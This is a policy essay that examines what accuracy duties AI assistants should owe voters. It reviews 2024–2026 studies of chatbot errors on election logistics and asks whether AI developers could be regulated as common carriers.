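# What Civic Duties General-Purpose AI Assistants Should Carry, and on What Basis

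## What does it mean to give an AI assistant a civic duty?

A general-purpose AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary written language on nearly any subject. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Some assistants are separate apps or websites, while others are built into search engines, where they write a summary above the list of links. People ask them about public life, such as when the voter registration deadline is, what a new law requires, or who is running for mayor. A civic duty for assistants would be an obligation that the companies behind them owe to the public concerning the quality of those answers.

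AI assistants have a large audience. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the research organisation ISD, reports that roughly a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily. Few voters knowingly go to a chatbot for election information, but about 60 percent of Americans report reading AI-written summaries of search results, so many people will see an assistant's answer to a voting question without looking for one.

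### How an assistant produces an answer

The company that trains the model and offers the assistant is its developer. Training begins with an enormous amount of text. OpenAI uses material publicly available on the internet, material it gets through partnerships, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. In pre-training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. Nobody writes down a rule about Arizona ballots, but the developer does choose which text to include and when to stop collecting it. If a law changes after that date, the model won't reflect the change until someone trains it again.

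A model at that stage can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant until the developer tunes it. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes a method in which people write sample answers and compare rival ones, which pushes the model toward the behaviour the company wants. Tuning gives the developer a lot of influence over how the model answers. Someone has to decide whether the better reply to a voter is the short one or the one that includes all the exceptions, and a company that rewards brevity may well get a model that leaves exceptions out.

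OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out the company's aims for this behaviour, ranks instructions by authority: rules that nobody outside the company can override, then instructions from businesses that build on its models (called "deployers" here and "developers" by OpenAI), then instructions from users, then guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults, which a user or deployer can override, but only by explicit instruction. The rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override are mostly prohibitions, such as those against helping with catastrophic or physical harm. OpenAI separately promises never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

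Those hidden instructions matter because the model receives them along with the user's question. The developer can place a system message before the question, and a deployer can add another. For example, a city that builds an assistant into its website might restrict it to city services. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know such messages exist.

Many assistants can also search the web. The model sends a query, a search program returns pages, and their text is added to the conversation. Gray and Block's *Beyond the Search Bar* explains that the system then selects the details it scores as most relevant and composes new text by predicting probable wording. The process includes some controlled randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. The developer chooses whether search runs and where the facts come from. For the 2026 US midterms, according to OpenAI's *Election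 information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT drew registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local election officials. Plain web search protects less well against errors, because official pages can be out of date. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Election Day Operations* page still lists registration deadlines from 2020 and contains several paragraphs of placeholder Latin.

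Finally, the model writes an answer or declines to, which also reflects the developer's choices. For example, a company could have its assistant refer users to an official website for every election question and write nothing else.

No employee of the developer writes the answer a user receives, and usually none reads it. The user supplies the question, strangers wrote much of the source text, and the developer arranged nearly everything between those inputs and the answer. Whether each legal category applies depends on how one weighs these contributions.

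### Three kinds of civic question

A civic question is one about taking part in public life, such as how to vote, what a law requires, or who is standing for office. Some have a right answer that anyone can look up, while others have no right answer.

Public authorities set procedural facts, such as deadlines and identification rules, and can change them. Arizona moved its 2026 primary to July 21 early that year, and de la Fuente and colleagues found that in June one model still gave the old date, August 4.

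Facts can inform contested political questions, such as whether identification laws are worth the trouble they cause, but can't settle them. Some questions involve both procedure and political disagreement. One prompt in the same study asked why Arizona uses ballot drop boxes when there is evidence of individuals dropping in several ballots at once. Part of that can be checked, since the Arizona Secretary of State lists caregivers, family members and household members among those who may return another person's ballot. The rest is an argument about how much risk an election system should tolerate.

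Some users also ask for advice on how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic voting options and wanted above all to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election. An election office could have checked the premises of Claude's advice, such as who was on the ballot and how many candidates advance, but it could not have certified the advice itself as correct.

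An obligation to be accurate therefore fits procedural facts best. On contested matters and voting advice, it applies only to the factual parts, and people tend to demand even-handedness in the rest. OpenAI draws a similar line in its own product, using partner data for voting logistics and testing everything more argumentative for political bias.

### A voter in Arizona

A voter in Arizona moved across town last year and updated her voter registration, but her driver's licence still shows her old address. A few days before the election, she asks an AI assistant what identification she must bring to the polls. It tells her to bring a valid photo ID, such as an Arizona driver's licence, or, failing that, two documents with her name and address, such as a utility bill and a bank statement. Nothing in the answer is false. She takes the licence and leaves the utility bill at home.

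The answer omits one condition. Under the Arizona Legislature's *16-579. Procedure for obtaining ballot by elector*, the name and address on a photo ID must reasonably appear to match the precinct register, the list of voters that poll workers consult. If the address does not match, or the ID is a passport, which shows no address, the voter needs a second item, such as that utility bill. A voter without the required identification can cast only a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they confirm that it should count. The rule did not change in the 2026 election. That November, voters rejected Prop. 144, which would have tightened the state's voting rules and required identification from people who vote by mail (Hupka, 2026, *Arizonans reject major changes to state’s election procedures*).

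The harm is easy to overstate. According to VoteRiders, which advises voters on identification, a voter whose ID doesn't match the register casts a provisional ballot and need do nothing more, since officials confirm her eligibility. A voter who brings no accepted ID, it says, must return with it by 7 p.m. on Election Day, or show it at a county office within five days of a federal election. The City of Tolleson's *Identification At the Vote Centers* page doesn't make this distinction and states that anyone with insufficient ID must supply it afterwards for the ballot to count. So the Arizona voter faces, at best, some delay while officials check her ballot and, at worst, a second trip that she may not know she has to make.

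The omission may not have started with the assistant. The Arizona Citizens Clean Elections Commission, an official source, answers "What ID do I need to vote in Arizona?" on its *ID at the Polls* page with two options: one photo ID with the voter's name and address, or two non-photo documents that together confirm both. That answer doesn't mention photo IDs with an old address, which the page covers two questions later. A person scrolling through the page would probably see that advice, but an assistant that reproduced only the top entry would omit it.

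De la Fuente and colleagues, who put nearly the same Arizona question to six models, counted an answer as incomplete when its core was correct but a voter who followed it could still lose a ballot, miss a deadline or get turned away. The category also included vague and hedging answers, and it made up about 16 percent of the English answers to ordinary voter questions. States United's *AI and Elections* found that incomplete answers persisted even as accuracy improved. An omission of this kind is a better test of a proposed duty than a glaring error, because a rule that catches only false statements would miss it.

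### What kind of duty

Most people would feel that the company had let this voter down, because she relied on the answer, the company had offered a product for answering questions, and it could have given her a better answer. That is a moral judgement and doesn't depend on a statute. A legal duty also requires that someone can enforce it, perhaps the voter in court or a regulator, and that a breach has consequences such as damages, a fine or an order to fix the product. Voluntary commitments fall between the two. OpenAI chose to add the Democracy Works data and links to official sources, but that choice alone doesn't give a misinformed voter a legal claim.

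Strictly speaking, the assistant cannot owe anybody anything, because it has no money and cannot appear in court. Air Canada argued otherwise after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that it refused to honour. The airline claimed that the bot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts that the airline lost and was held responsible for the chatbot's words, just as it would be for its own website.

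The duty, then, falls on a company, but the behaviour the company builds into its model may not match that duty. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec intends, partly because training can never cover every situation and partly because a model can learn the right outputs for the wrong reasons. A developer could tune in good faith for complete answers and still release a model that omits the address condition. It would then have breached an outcome duty, which requires the correct answer. But if it had taken the steps a process duty requires, such as testing, sourcing and correcting, it would have met that duty even though the voter went to the polls with the wrong papers.

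Forbidding lies is also very different from requiring accuracy. The Arizona Secretary of State warns that it is illegal to knowingly send out false information about the time, place or manner of voting in order to keep people from casting ballots. The answer about the driver's licence met none of these conditions, since it contained no false statement, nobody knew about the gap, and nobody wanted her to stay home. OpenAI's own rules against election interference don't help her either, because they restrict what users may do with the product.

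An affirmative accuracy duty requires the company to take steps to be right. In this case, the company would have to check the official rule, keep up with changes to it, and include the address condition in the answer. This is far more demanding than a ban. It is also harder to enforce, because somebody has to decide how complete an answer must be. The Arizona statute runs to many paragraphs, and a reply that repeated them all would be accurate but nearly useless.

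### Four older categories

The law already has rules for several kinds of business that carry other people's words or publish their own. Schneier and Sanders start with two of these, the carrier and the publisher, and complain that internet companies have long claimed to be whichever suited them at the time. A third is the distributor, such as a bookshop. The fourth is the protected intermediary. In the United States, its protection comes from Section 230, a 1996 statute that shields online services from liability for what other people supply.

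| Category | Control over content | Liability for content | Duty to serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common carrier (telephone company) | None: it transmits whatever customers say | Generally none | Yes, all comers on equal terms |
| Publisher (newspaper) | Full: it selects and edits | Liable when the content is unlawful, for instance defamatory | None |
| Distributor (bookshop) | Chooses what to stock, but not the wording | Generally liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the content was unlawful | None |
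| Protected intermediary (online forum) | Can host, arrange and remove what others supply | Immune for other people's content, liable for its own | None |

These categories give rather odd results in the Arizona voter's case. As a common carrier, the developer would have to serve her like anyone else, but it would owe her nothing for what the answer left out. As a publisher, it would be liable for the words only if they were unlawful, and an incomplete list of identification documents is not defamatory. As a distributor, its liability would depend on what it knew, so it might matter whether a county official had reported the gap the week before, but the content would still have to be unlawful.

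An intermediary's immunity depends on who wrote the words. Gray and Block argue that this immunity fits AI search badly, because it normally leaves an injured person free to pursue the original author, and with AI search there may be no such author. The Clean Elections Commission published the advice about mismatched addresses, but it was lost before it reached the voter's screen.

The table has no column for accuracy because none of the four categories has a general obligation to be accurate. A newspaper that prints the wrong polling hours usually runs a correction, but in the United States it does so mostly out of custom and professional pride.

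## How well do assistants answer questions about voting and government?

The lack of a general duty to be accurate would matter little if assistants were nearly always right about civic matters, or if almost nobody asked them. Researchers have tested the main assistants repeatedly since 2024, and the published failure rates for 2026 range from 0 to 90 percent. The rates differ mostly because each team asked different questions and defined failure differently.

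### How many people ask

In a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults, 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, mostly about candidates or issues (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That is still roughly 20 million people. In a June report, 13 percent of adults said they used chatbots to get news (Pew Research Center, 2026).

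Many more people see AI answers through search. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15 percent of 1,892 voters polled in May planned to seek political information from chatbots. Caucus AI also found that 62 percent planned to look up candidates on Google, according to *Voters are using AI to fact-check* in Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections. Surveys that ask only about chatbots will miss many of the voters who use Google this way.

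British figures are consistent with this. The think tank Demos asked UK adults about AI chatbots and AI search services together, and one in five said they had used one to find information about the 2026 elections. The wording of the question probably explains some of the gap between 8 percent and 20 percent.

### Errors of fact

The best-known early test is now mainly useful as a baseline, because the models it covered are several generations old. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reports on a workshop where experts graded answers from five leading models. A majority of testers marked about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' article of the same title. Meta's Llama 2 stated that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. Participants also rated 40 percent of the answers harmful, according to an Associated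 Press account carried by PBS.

Later assistants did much better on basic questions. States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, the two products American voters are most likely to come across. In autumn 2025 it collected 497 answers in six states to three questions: how to register to vote, when the primary is, and when the general election is. It found a verifiable error in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's. In January and February 2026 it collected 402 answers to a wider set of questions in three states and found no errors.

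The zero is a little less impressive than it looks because at least 79 of the 402 responses consisted only of links, so they contained no statement that could be wrong. The team also changed both the questions and the states between rounds, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the later questions were more varied, and the improvement is probably real.

Errors reappeared when the questions were harder. In mid-June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, and five contained false or misleading claims. For each ordinary question, the team wrote a full reference answer from official sources, and seven analysts then compared the models' answers with it. In English, 29 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were incomplete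 or unclear (16 percent), outdated (6 percent) or inaccurate (6 percent). The parts don't add up to 29 because of rounding.

The team concluded that the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12 percent of the total, could mislead voters badly enough to affect their ability to vote. That figure is arguably too low, because it excludes incomplete answers such as the one that misled the Arizona voter whose licence showed an old address.

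OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete English answers 89 percent of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent. The other four models, from xAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61 and 66 percent.

Many errors came from rules that had recently changed. In 2026, Arizona voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days, so a voter who relied on it could be two days late. In Pennsylvania, every model stated in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the envelope had a missing or wrong date, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. That mistake is less dangerous because a voter who believes it will date the envelope carefully, but one who has already mailed her ballot may assume her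 vote is lost.

The differences between states suggest who could have prevented the errors. In Arizona no model exceeded 70 percent, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find. In North Carolina the scores ranged from 27 to 87 percent, and in Ohio from 30 to 83. A developer whose model did badly in either state can't easily blame the public record, because a competitor's model did much better with the same record.

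There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers ran each prompt once, and a model can answer differently the next time. They reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may not include the hidden instructions and election safeguards of the consumer apps. They entered the prompts for Meta's model by hand, so its results aren't strictly comparable with the others. They chose the ten states partly because of recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies, so the 29 percent probably overstates the national rate.

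A larger test used prompts closer to what voters type, taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presents interim results from Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that commissioned a consultancy to question seven AI products about 63 close races. The researchers had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers on voting logistics gave a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day.

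Gardner reports that accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Gardner put off publishing the full methodology until the final report, so the ranking is provisional. But de la Fuente and colleagues, using different questions and graders, also found ChatGPT's model well ahead of Claude's.

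Assistants do worse when the task has several steps. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides in October. Given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find the congressional district 48 percent of the time, and 22 percent of the districts they did name were wrong, so only about four guides in ten put the voter in the right district. ChatGPT told one Missouri voter about a Senate race that wasn't happening. The false information usually came from AI-generated websites. The wrong districts are more worrying than the missing ones, because voters can tell when a guide doesn't name their district.

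### What the answers leave out

States United found its worst results when it asked who was running. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9 percent of its answers about races for governor, and Google's summaries did so in 44.4 percent. Arizona accounted for much of this, because at least nine people had declared for governor there and others were still filing. Both products relied heavily on Wikipedia for candidate questions and almost never linked to a state election site. Such omissions matter to lesser-known candidates, even if every name listed is correct.

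Models sometimes leave out a fact that they give when asked about it directly. Utah asks mail voters to write four identifying digits on the ballot envelope, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the digits, and four of those nine explained the signature check. Voters who don't know about the rule can't ask about it directly, so they get the less complete answers.

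A referral to an official source can partly make up for an omission. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4 percent of the answers that States United collected. The share was 88.2 percent for questions about where to find the nearest polling place and 33.6 percent for all other questions. States United's explanation is that an assistant doesn't have the voter's address, so it has little choice but to send her to the state's lookup tool.

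Google made a more drastic change while that study was running. Around February 2, 2026, its AI search feature began answering election questions with little more than a list of links. Its earlier summaries had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links, and 55.6 percent of them had mentioned a state election site. The new responses averaged 9.6 links and contained only nine words of standard text, so none recommended an official site. Written summaries returned on some days in February, and spot checks suggested that Google kept providing them for other subjects throughout.

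Google's reasons for this are unclear. The researchers asked Google AI and got an answer about accuracy, invented facts, publishers' complaints and making AI search easier to monetise. States United treats the mention of money as an admission. That mention deserves much less weight, because a model has no reliable access to its company's reasons and can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

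The change exposes a problem with any duty that covers only false statements, because a company can bring its error rate to zero by no longer writing answers. Some voters would be better off with ten links than with a wrong deadline, but those who need help deciding which link to trust no longer get it.

### Other languages and other countries

Accuracy falls when the question is in Spanish. Across all six models, de la Fuente and colleagues rated 71 percent of English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent of Spanish ones. GPT-5.5's rate was 7 points lower in Spanish, while the rates for DeepSeek's and Meta's models were more than 20 points lower, at 40 and 38 percent. In Minnesota, the overall rate was 77 percent in English and 50 percent in Spanish. When the question was whether one can vote by mail, only 42 percent of Spanish answers were complete.

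About two-thirds of the decline came from omissions. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often lacked the exceptions and deadlines a voter needs. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. The share of outdated and inaccurate answers rose too, from 12 to 18 percent. Spanish answers that cited no sources, probably because the model hadn't searched the web, were complete less than one time in ten.

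Gardner found that 32 percent of Spanish voting questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15 percent of those citations led to a page in Spanish. Election offices share some responsibility, since assistants can't link to Spanish pages that the offices haven't published.

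Tests outside the United States have found similar weaknesses. Anchor Change reports that Demos asked five AI services about three real Scottish constituencies and got misinformation in response to 34 percent of the questions. Some answers falsely said that voters needed identification at the polling station. Others gave the wrong election date or included a made-up scandal. Local Government Lawyer notes that the test took place on a single day. One of the five services was Replika, which few people would consult about an election. Anchor Change's author, who sits on the board of Democracy Works, suspects that the companies hadn't prepared for Scotland.

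For Sri Lanka's 2025 local elections, Democracy Reporting International asked four chatbots 18 questions in English, Tamil and Sinhala. Gemini did best, giving false or misleading answers to 10.4 percent of the questions about the electoral process, followed by Copilot at 16.7 percent. American elections get more preparation and press coverage than almost any others, so American results may well be close to the best case.

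### When the user starts with a false claim

On the evidence so far, chatbots mostly refute election conspiracy theories that users bring up, though many people feared they would repeat them. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote leading questions about topics such as noncitizen voting and rigged machines. The models refuted the question's claim in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. A language model did most of the grading, but analysts checked 5 percent of its verdicts and agreed with at least 92 percent of those.

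The assistants handled rumours better than ordinary questions about deadlines and documents, probably because journalists have already checked the famous rumours and the models can draw on their work. They did worse on vaguer subjects, where they had less to draw on. Only Grok refuted a claim about "ballot harvesting" (one person collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The test used single questions, but a user who argues back for ten minutes might get a more agreeable answer.

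Assistants have more trouble with uncertain evidence than with plainly false claims. *Polistemics* (2026), a benchmark that covers two elections and three models, found that the models performed well overall but were not cautious enough when the evidence was inconclusive. De la Fuente and colleagues found a similar problem in answers about procedures, where models often stated a conditional or recently changed rule as if it were certain.

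### The 90 percent figure

*Introducing NewsBench*, from Forum AI, a company that evaluates how models handle news, describes 12,542 answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care and other subjects. Former officials, economists and journalists from both parties defined what a good answer looks like. The company then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time, and used them to grade all the answers.

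Nearly 36 percent of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error, and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Star. More than half of the answers therefore failed even though the judges found no factual error in them. An answer could fail for a partisan lean or for citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited the Chinese state tabloid Global Times, which is an odd source for the question, but a user could still have learned the right answer.

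The published rates don't fully explain the 90 percent. Across all subjects, about 30 percent of answers had a factual error, almost a quarter failed the neutrality check and about 15 percent cited state-controlled media, so at most roughly 70 percent had any of these faults. Either election answers did much worse than average on neutrality or sourcing, or the source test must cover much more than state media.

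The 36 percent figure is more useful, but it covers far more than voting because Forum AI counts Iran, the economy and public opinion among the topics relevant to voters. One of its published examples is an error that could influence how someone votes without affecting her ability to vote. Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent.

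The automated judges are another weak point. They agree with the expert consensus on only 86 percent of verdicts, and Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* acknowledges that no automated system will always match human judgement. Anthropic responded by asking to see the underlying data. Even so, the order of the models looks familiar. Across all subjects, ChatGPT had an error in about 9 percent of answers, Gemini in 25, Claude in 41 and Grok in 43.

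### Why the results disagree

Applying the different scoring rules to a single answer reduces the disagreement. The table applies them to the reply to the Arizona voter, which contained no false statement but left out the rule about old addresses.

| Study | Typical subject | What counts as a failure | Share failing | Likely verdict on the Arizona answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, second round | Registration, dates, voting by mail | A false statement | 0% | Accurate |
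| Gardner, October sample | Voting logistics, as people search for them | A stated fact that is wrong or outdated | 13.9% | Accurate |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English | State rules, many of them conditional or new | Anything false, outdated or missing that could trip up a voter | 29% | Incomplete |
| Forum AI's test in The Star, election questions | Campaigns, policy and current events | A factual error, bias or a poor source | 90% | Acceptable, if its sources and tone passed |

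The choice of questions matters at least as much. Nearly every assistant can now give the date of a general election, but many of them cannot correctly explain a rule that changed last year and has three exceptions. An average score over both kinds of question depends mostly on how many of each the researchers included.

Studies that grade only a model's text miss features that an app may add. For example, Claude's election answers appear with a banner that sends people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service. OpenAI's partnership with Democracy Works came too late to show fully in tests from June. But tests may also overstate how well assistants do, because researchers write tidy questions and real people often don't. In an audit of six chatbots on the day's news, Stanford HAI reports "acute fragility under imperfect prompts".

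All of these tests are snapshots of products that change every few months. Researchers at MIT have built a dashboard that tracks chatbots' answers about the midterms in real time (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Continuous testing like this suits the problem better than an annual report.

Nearly all of this work concerns elections, which get more attention from officials and reporters than any other part of public life. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less visible civic processes. Little is known about how well assistants explain a zoning appeal or a school board's rules.

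### Has a wrong answer cost anyone a vote?

Nobody seems to have measured how many votes are lost because of assistants' answers. In every study described here, researchers asked the questions, so no real voter acted on the answers. Someone would have to link what an assistant told particular people to what happened when they tried to vote. That is hard because the companies hold the conversations while election offices hold the voting records, and a rejected ballot doesn't show where the voter got her information.

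About 300,000 Americans may have gotten a chatbot answer about voting logistics that could mislead them. This rough estimate assumes that a quarter of the 20 million or so who used chatbots for election information asked about logistics, which is a guess, and that 5.9 percent of those got such an answer, as in Gardner's sample. Most of the 300,000 probably voted without trouble, because they had voted before, checked elsewhere or never needed the detail that was wrong. The estimate leaves out people who read AI summaries in search engines, so the true number could be considerably larger.

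The harm from wrong answers depends on how much people trust them. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57 percent of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes, so many users know that the answers can be wrong. But Anchor Change reports polling in which 59 percent of voters who already use AI for political information trust what they get. Citations are a poor guide to quality. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers were the likeliest to contain buried errors, and de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear link between accuracy and the number or kind of sources cited, except that answers citing no sources did badly.

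The closest available evidence on how chatbots affect real people's knowledge is fairly reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues learned about as much as people who used ordinary search engines. But the finding concerns political issues, where a roughly correct answer can still be informative, whereas an answer that gets a registration deadline wrong by one day can cause someone to miss the chance to vote.

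## Can an assistant be regulated as a common carrier?

Some legislators and judges want to treat the largest internet companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on equal terms as telephone companies do, because a few platforms control so much of what the public sees. The same proposal could naturally extend to AI assistants. Common carrier status could give voters the right to use an assistant, but it would do little to make its answers correct and might make errors harder to prevent.

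### A bargain between government and business

Common carriage is a body of law that has governed transport and communications businesses for centuries. *Bargaining for Free Speech* (Candeub, 2020) describes it as a deal. The carrier gives up its right to discriminate by sender or content, and in return the government grants it privileges that ordinary businesses don't have, such as a protected monopoly, the power to take land for its lines, or immunity from suits over the content it carries. The public gets a network that anyone can use. Candeub, a law professor, had worked on lawsuits that accused Twitter of breaching a duty not to discriminate, so he had a stake in the argument.

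The terms of the deal have changed over time. Early English courts held innkeepers, porters and ferrymen strictly liable for customers' losses, even when they had been careful. Travellers often had only one inn or ferry to choose from, so they needed the protection. American courts later relaxed this liability but kept the duty to serve, and telegraph and telephone companies gained broad immunity from defamation suits.

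Legal scholars disagree about which businesses the deal covers. Ray argues in *Off the Rails* that courts have confused two separate rules. Under the older rule, a business was a carrier if it offered its services to the public generally and transported people or physical goods. It had to serve everyone and owed a strict duty of care. Under the second, water companies and other utilities had to serve everyone because they had accepted a government franchise, such as a legal monopoly or the right to lay pipes under public streets. They also had to charge reasonable rates, but they didn't owe the strict duty of care. Railroads met both tests, and Ray traces much of the later confusion to them.

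Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, doubts that there is a coherent law of carriage to recover. Reid argues that the rules for telephones, broadcasting and cable television developed separately, and that politicians now use the old name to make new regulation look respectable. Reid recommends treating three questions separately: which businesses are carriers, what rules they should follow, and whether the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, allows those rules. This is good advice for regulating assistants, because a duty to serve everyone might be sensible even if assistants aren't carriers.

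### How an assistant fares on each test

In *What's in a Name?*, Yoo (2024) examined the criteria judges have proposed for identifying common carriers and found only one sound. The paper is about social media, but most of its analysis also applies to assistants.

The weakest criterion is importance to the public. In 1876 the Supreme Court let Illinois regulate grain warehouses because they were "affected with a public interest". Information about voting would easily meet that test, but so would food, clothing and housing. The Court abandoned the test in 1934 as too vague to apply. Yoo also cites a 1970 case in which a federal appeals court refused to use the test to make the Chicago Tribune accept political advertisements. If a big-city newspaper didn't qualify in 1970, it is hard to see why ChatGPT would now.

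Market power is a more serious argument, although Yoo points out that inns and taxis had to serve everyone without being monopolies. The evidence on AI is mixed. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that four companies received nearly all of what businesses spend on access to AI models. Anthropic received 40 percent, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. But OpenAI alone had about half the market at the end of 2023, which suggests that a lead can disappear quickly. The figures also don't show which assistants voters use, and a voter who dislikes one assistant can open another within a minute. The Supreme Court has treated cable companies differently from newspapers partly because a cable company controlled the only wire into a customer's television, and no assistant has that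 kind of control.

Some judges would also consider whether a company belongs to the communications industry. Assistants probably belong to that industry, but so do newspapers and film studios. Candeub, who is sympathetic to carriage rules, concedes that this criterion is too general to decide cases.

Ray treats government favours as important to common-carrier status, while Yoo gives them very little weight. AI developers don't hold legal monopolies over answering questions, and they don't need to run wires under the streets to reach users. Ray counts public funding as a franchise too, so a developer that built its data centres with public money might come closer to qualifying as a common carrier. Yoo replies that broadcasters need licences and cable operators need franchises, yet courts haven't treated either as common carriers. Yoo adds that a government must state the duties attached to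 a benefit when the company accepts it, and can't add them years later. One federal judge, Andrew Oldham, has suggested that Section 230 was the favour that internet platforms received, but whether that statute protects AI assistants at all is disputed.

The criterion Yoo accepts is "holding out", meaning offering to serve all members of the public without bargaining with each one. Assistants do best on this test, since almost anyone can open one and type a question. But courts have found that social media platforms fail it, because users must accept terms of service and the platforms decide case by case what to publish. Similarly, developers set terms of use for their assistants, which decline some requests.

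Even a company that met this test could avoid common-carrier duties by changing what it offers. Google's switch from written election summaries to lists of links showed how quickly a company can stop offering to answer a whole class of questions. A carriage rule based on holding out would give other companies a reason to do the same.

### Carrying a message and writing one

All these tests assume that the business carries something, which is harder to show for an assistant than any of the criteria. A similar problem arose when Ohio's attorney general sued in 2021 to have Google Search declared a common carrier. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2025 because Google didn't transport people or property and because it used judgement in choosing results (MediaPost, *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results*). Ohio argued on appeal that information is a good that a company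 can transport (Perlman, 2025, *Ohio Asks To Revive Google Common Carrier Case*).

The appeals court rejected that argument in June 2026. *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the opinion, which divides a search into two parts. The query is in the user's own words, and the judges were willing to assume that Google might have a duty to transmit those fairly. But Google creates the results page by ranking, filtering and arranging material from its index, and the court wrote that "[t]raditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport."

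Ohio's suit concerned lists of links and began before Google added AI summaries, but the court's reasoning applies even more strongly to an assistant. Search results rearrange other people's work but leave the original pages available to read. When an assistant writes new sentences, the original wording can disappear. Goldman, who regards the lawsuit as a political stunt, half-jokingly predicts a second round of litigation over AI answers. The ruling came from one state appeals court applying Ohio law, so a court elsewhere could disagree.

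Federal communications law makes a similar distinction. As Yoo explains, it treats telecommunications companies as carriers when they transmit information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". In *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, Lawrence, who was policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, found that both industries need huge investment before they can serve anyone and can then serve each extra customer cheaply. But telephone networks only transmit content, while an AI model produces it.

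However, there is a good argument for treating an assistant as a common carrier, because the user begins every exchange, chooses the subject and often supplies the material. Someone who asks an assistant to translate her letter to the county clerk is using it much as people once used a telegraph office. The message is hers, and she could fairly complain if the company refused to translate it because of her politics. Telegraph operators also changed the form of messages, by encoding and decoding them.

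The old law also imposed the duty to serve on innkeepers, who sold food and a bed rather than transport, because a traveller at night had nowhere else to go. If a few companies controlled a service that people needed to deal with their government, users would depend on those companies in a similar way. The fact that a company wrote its own answers would do little to help someone shut out of the service.

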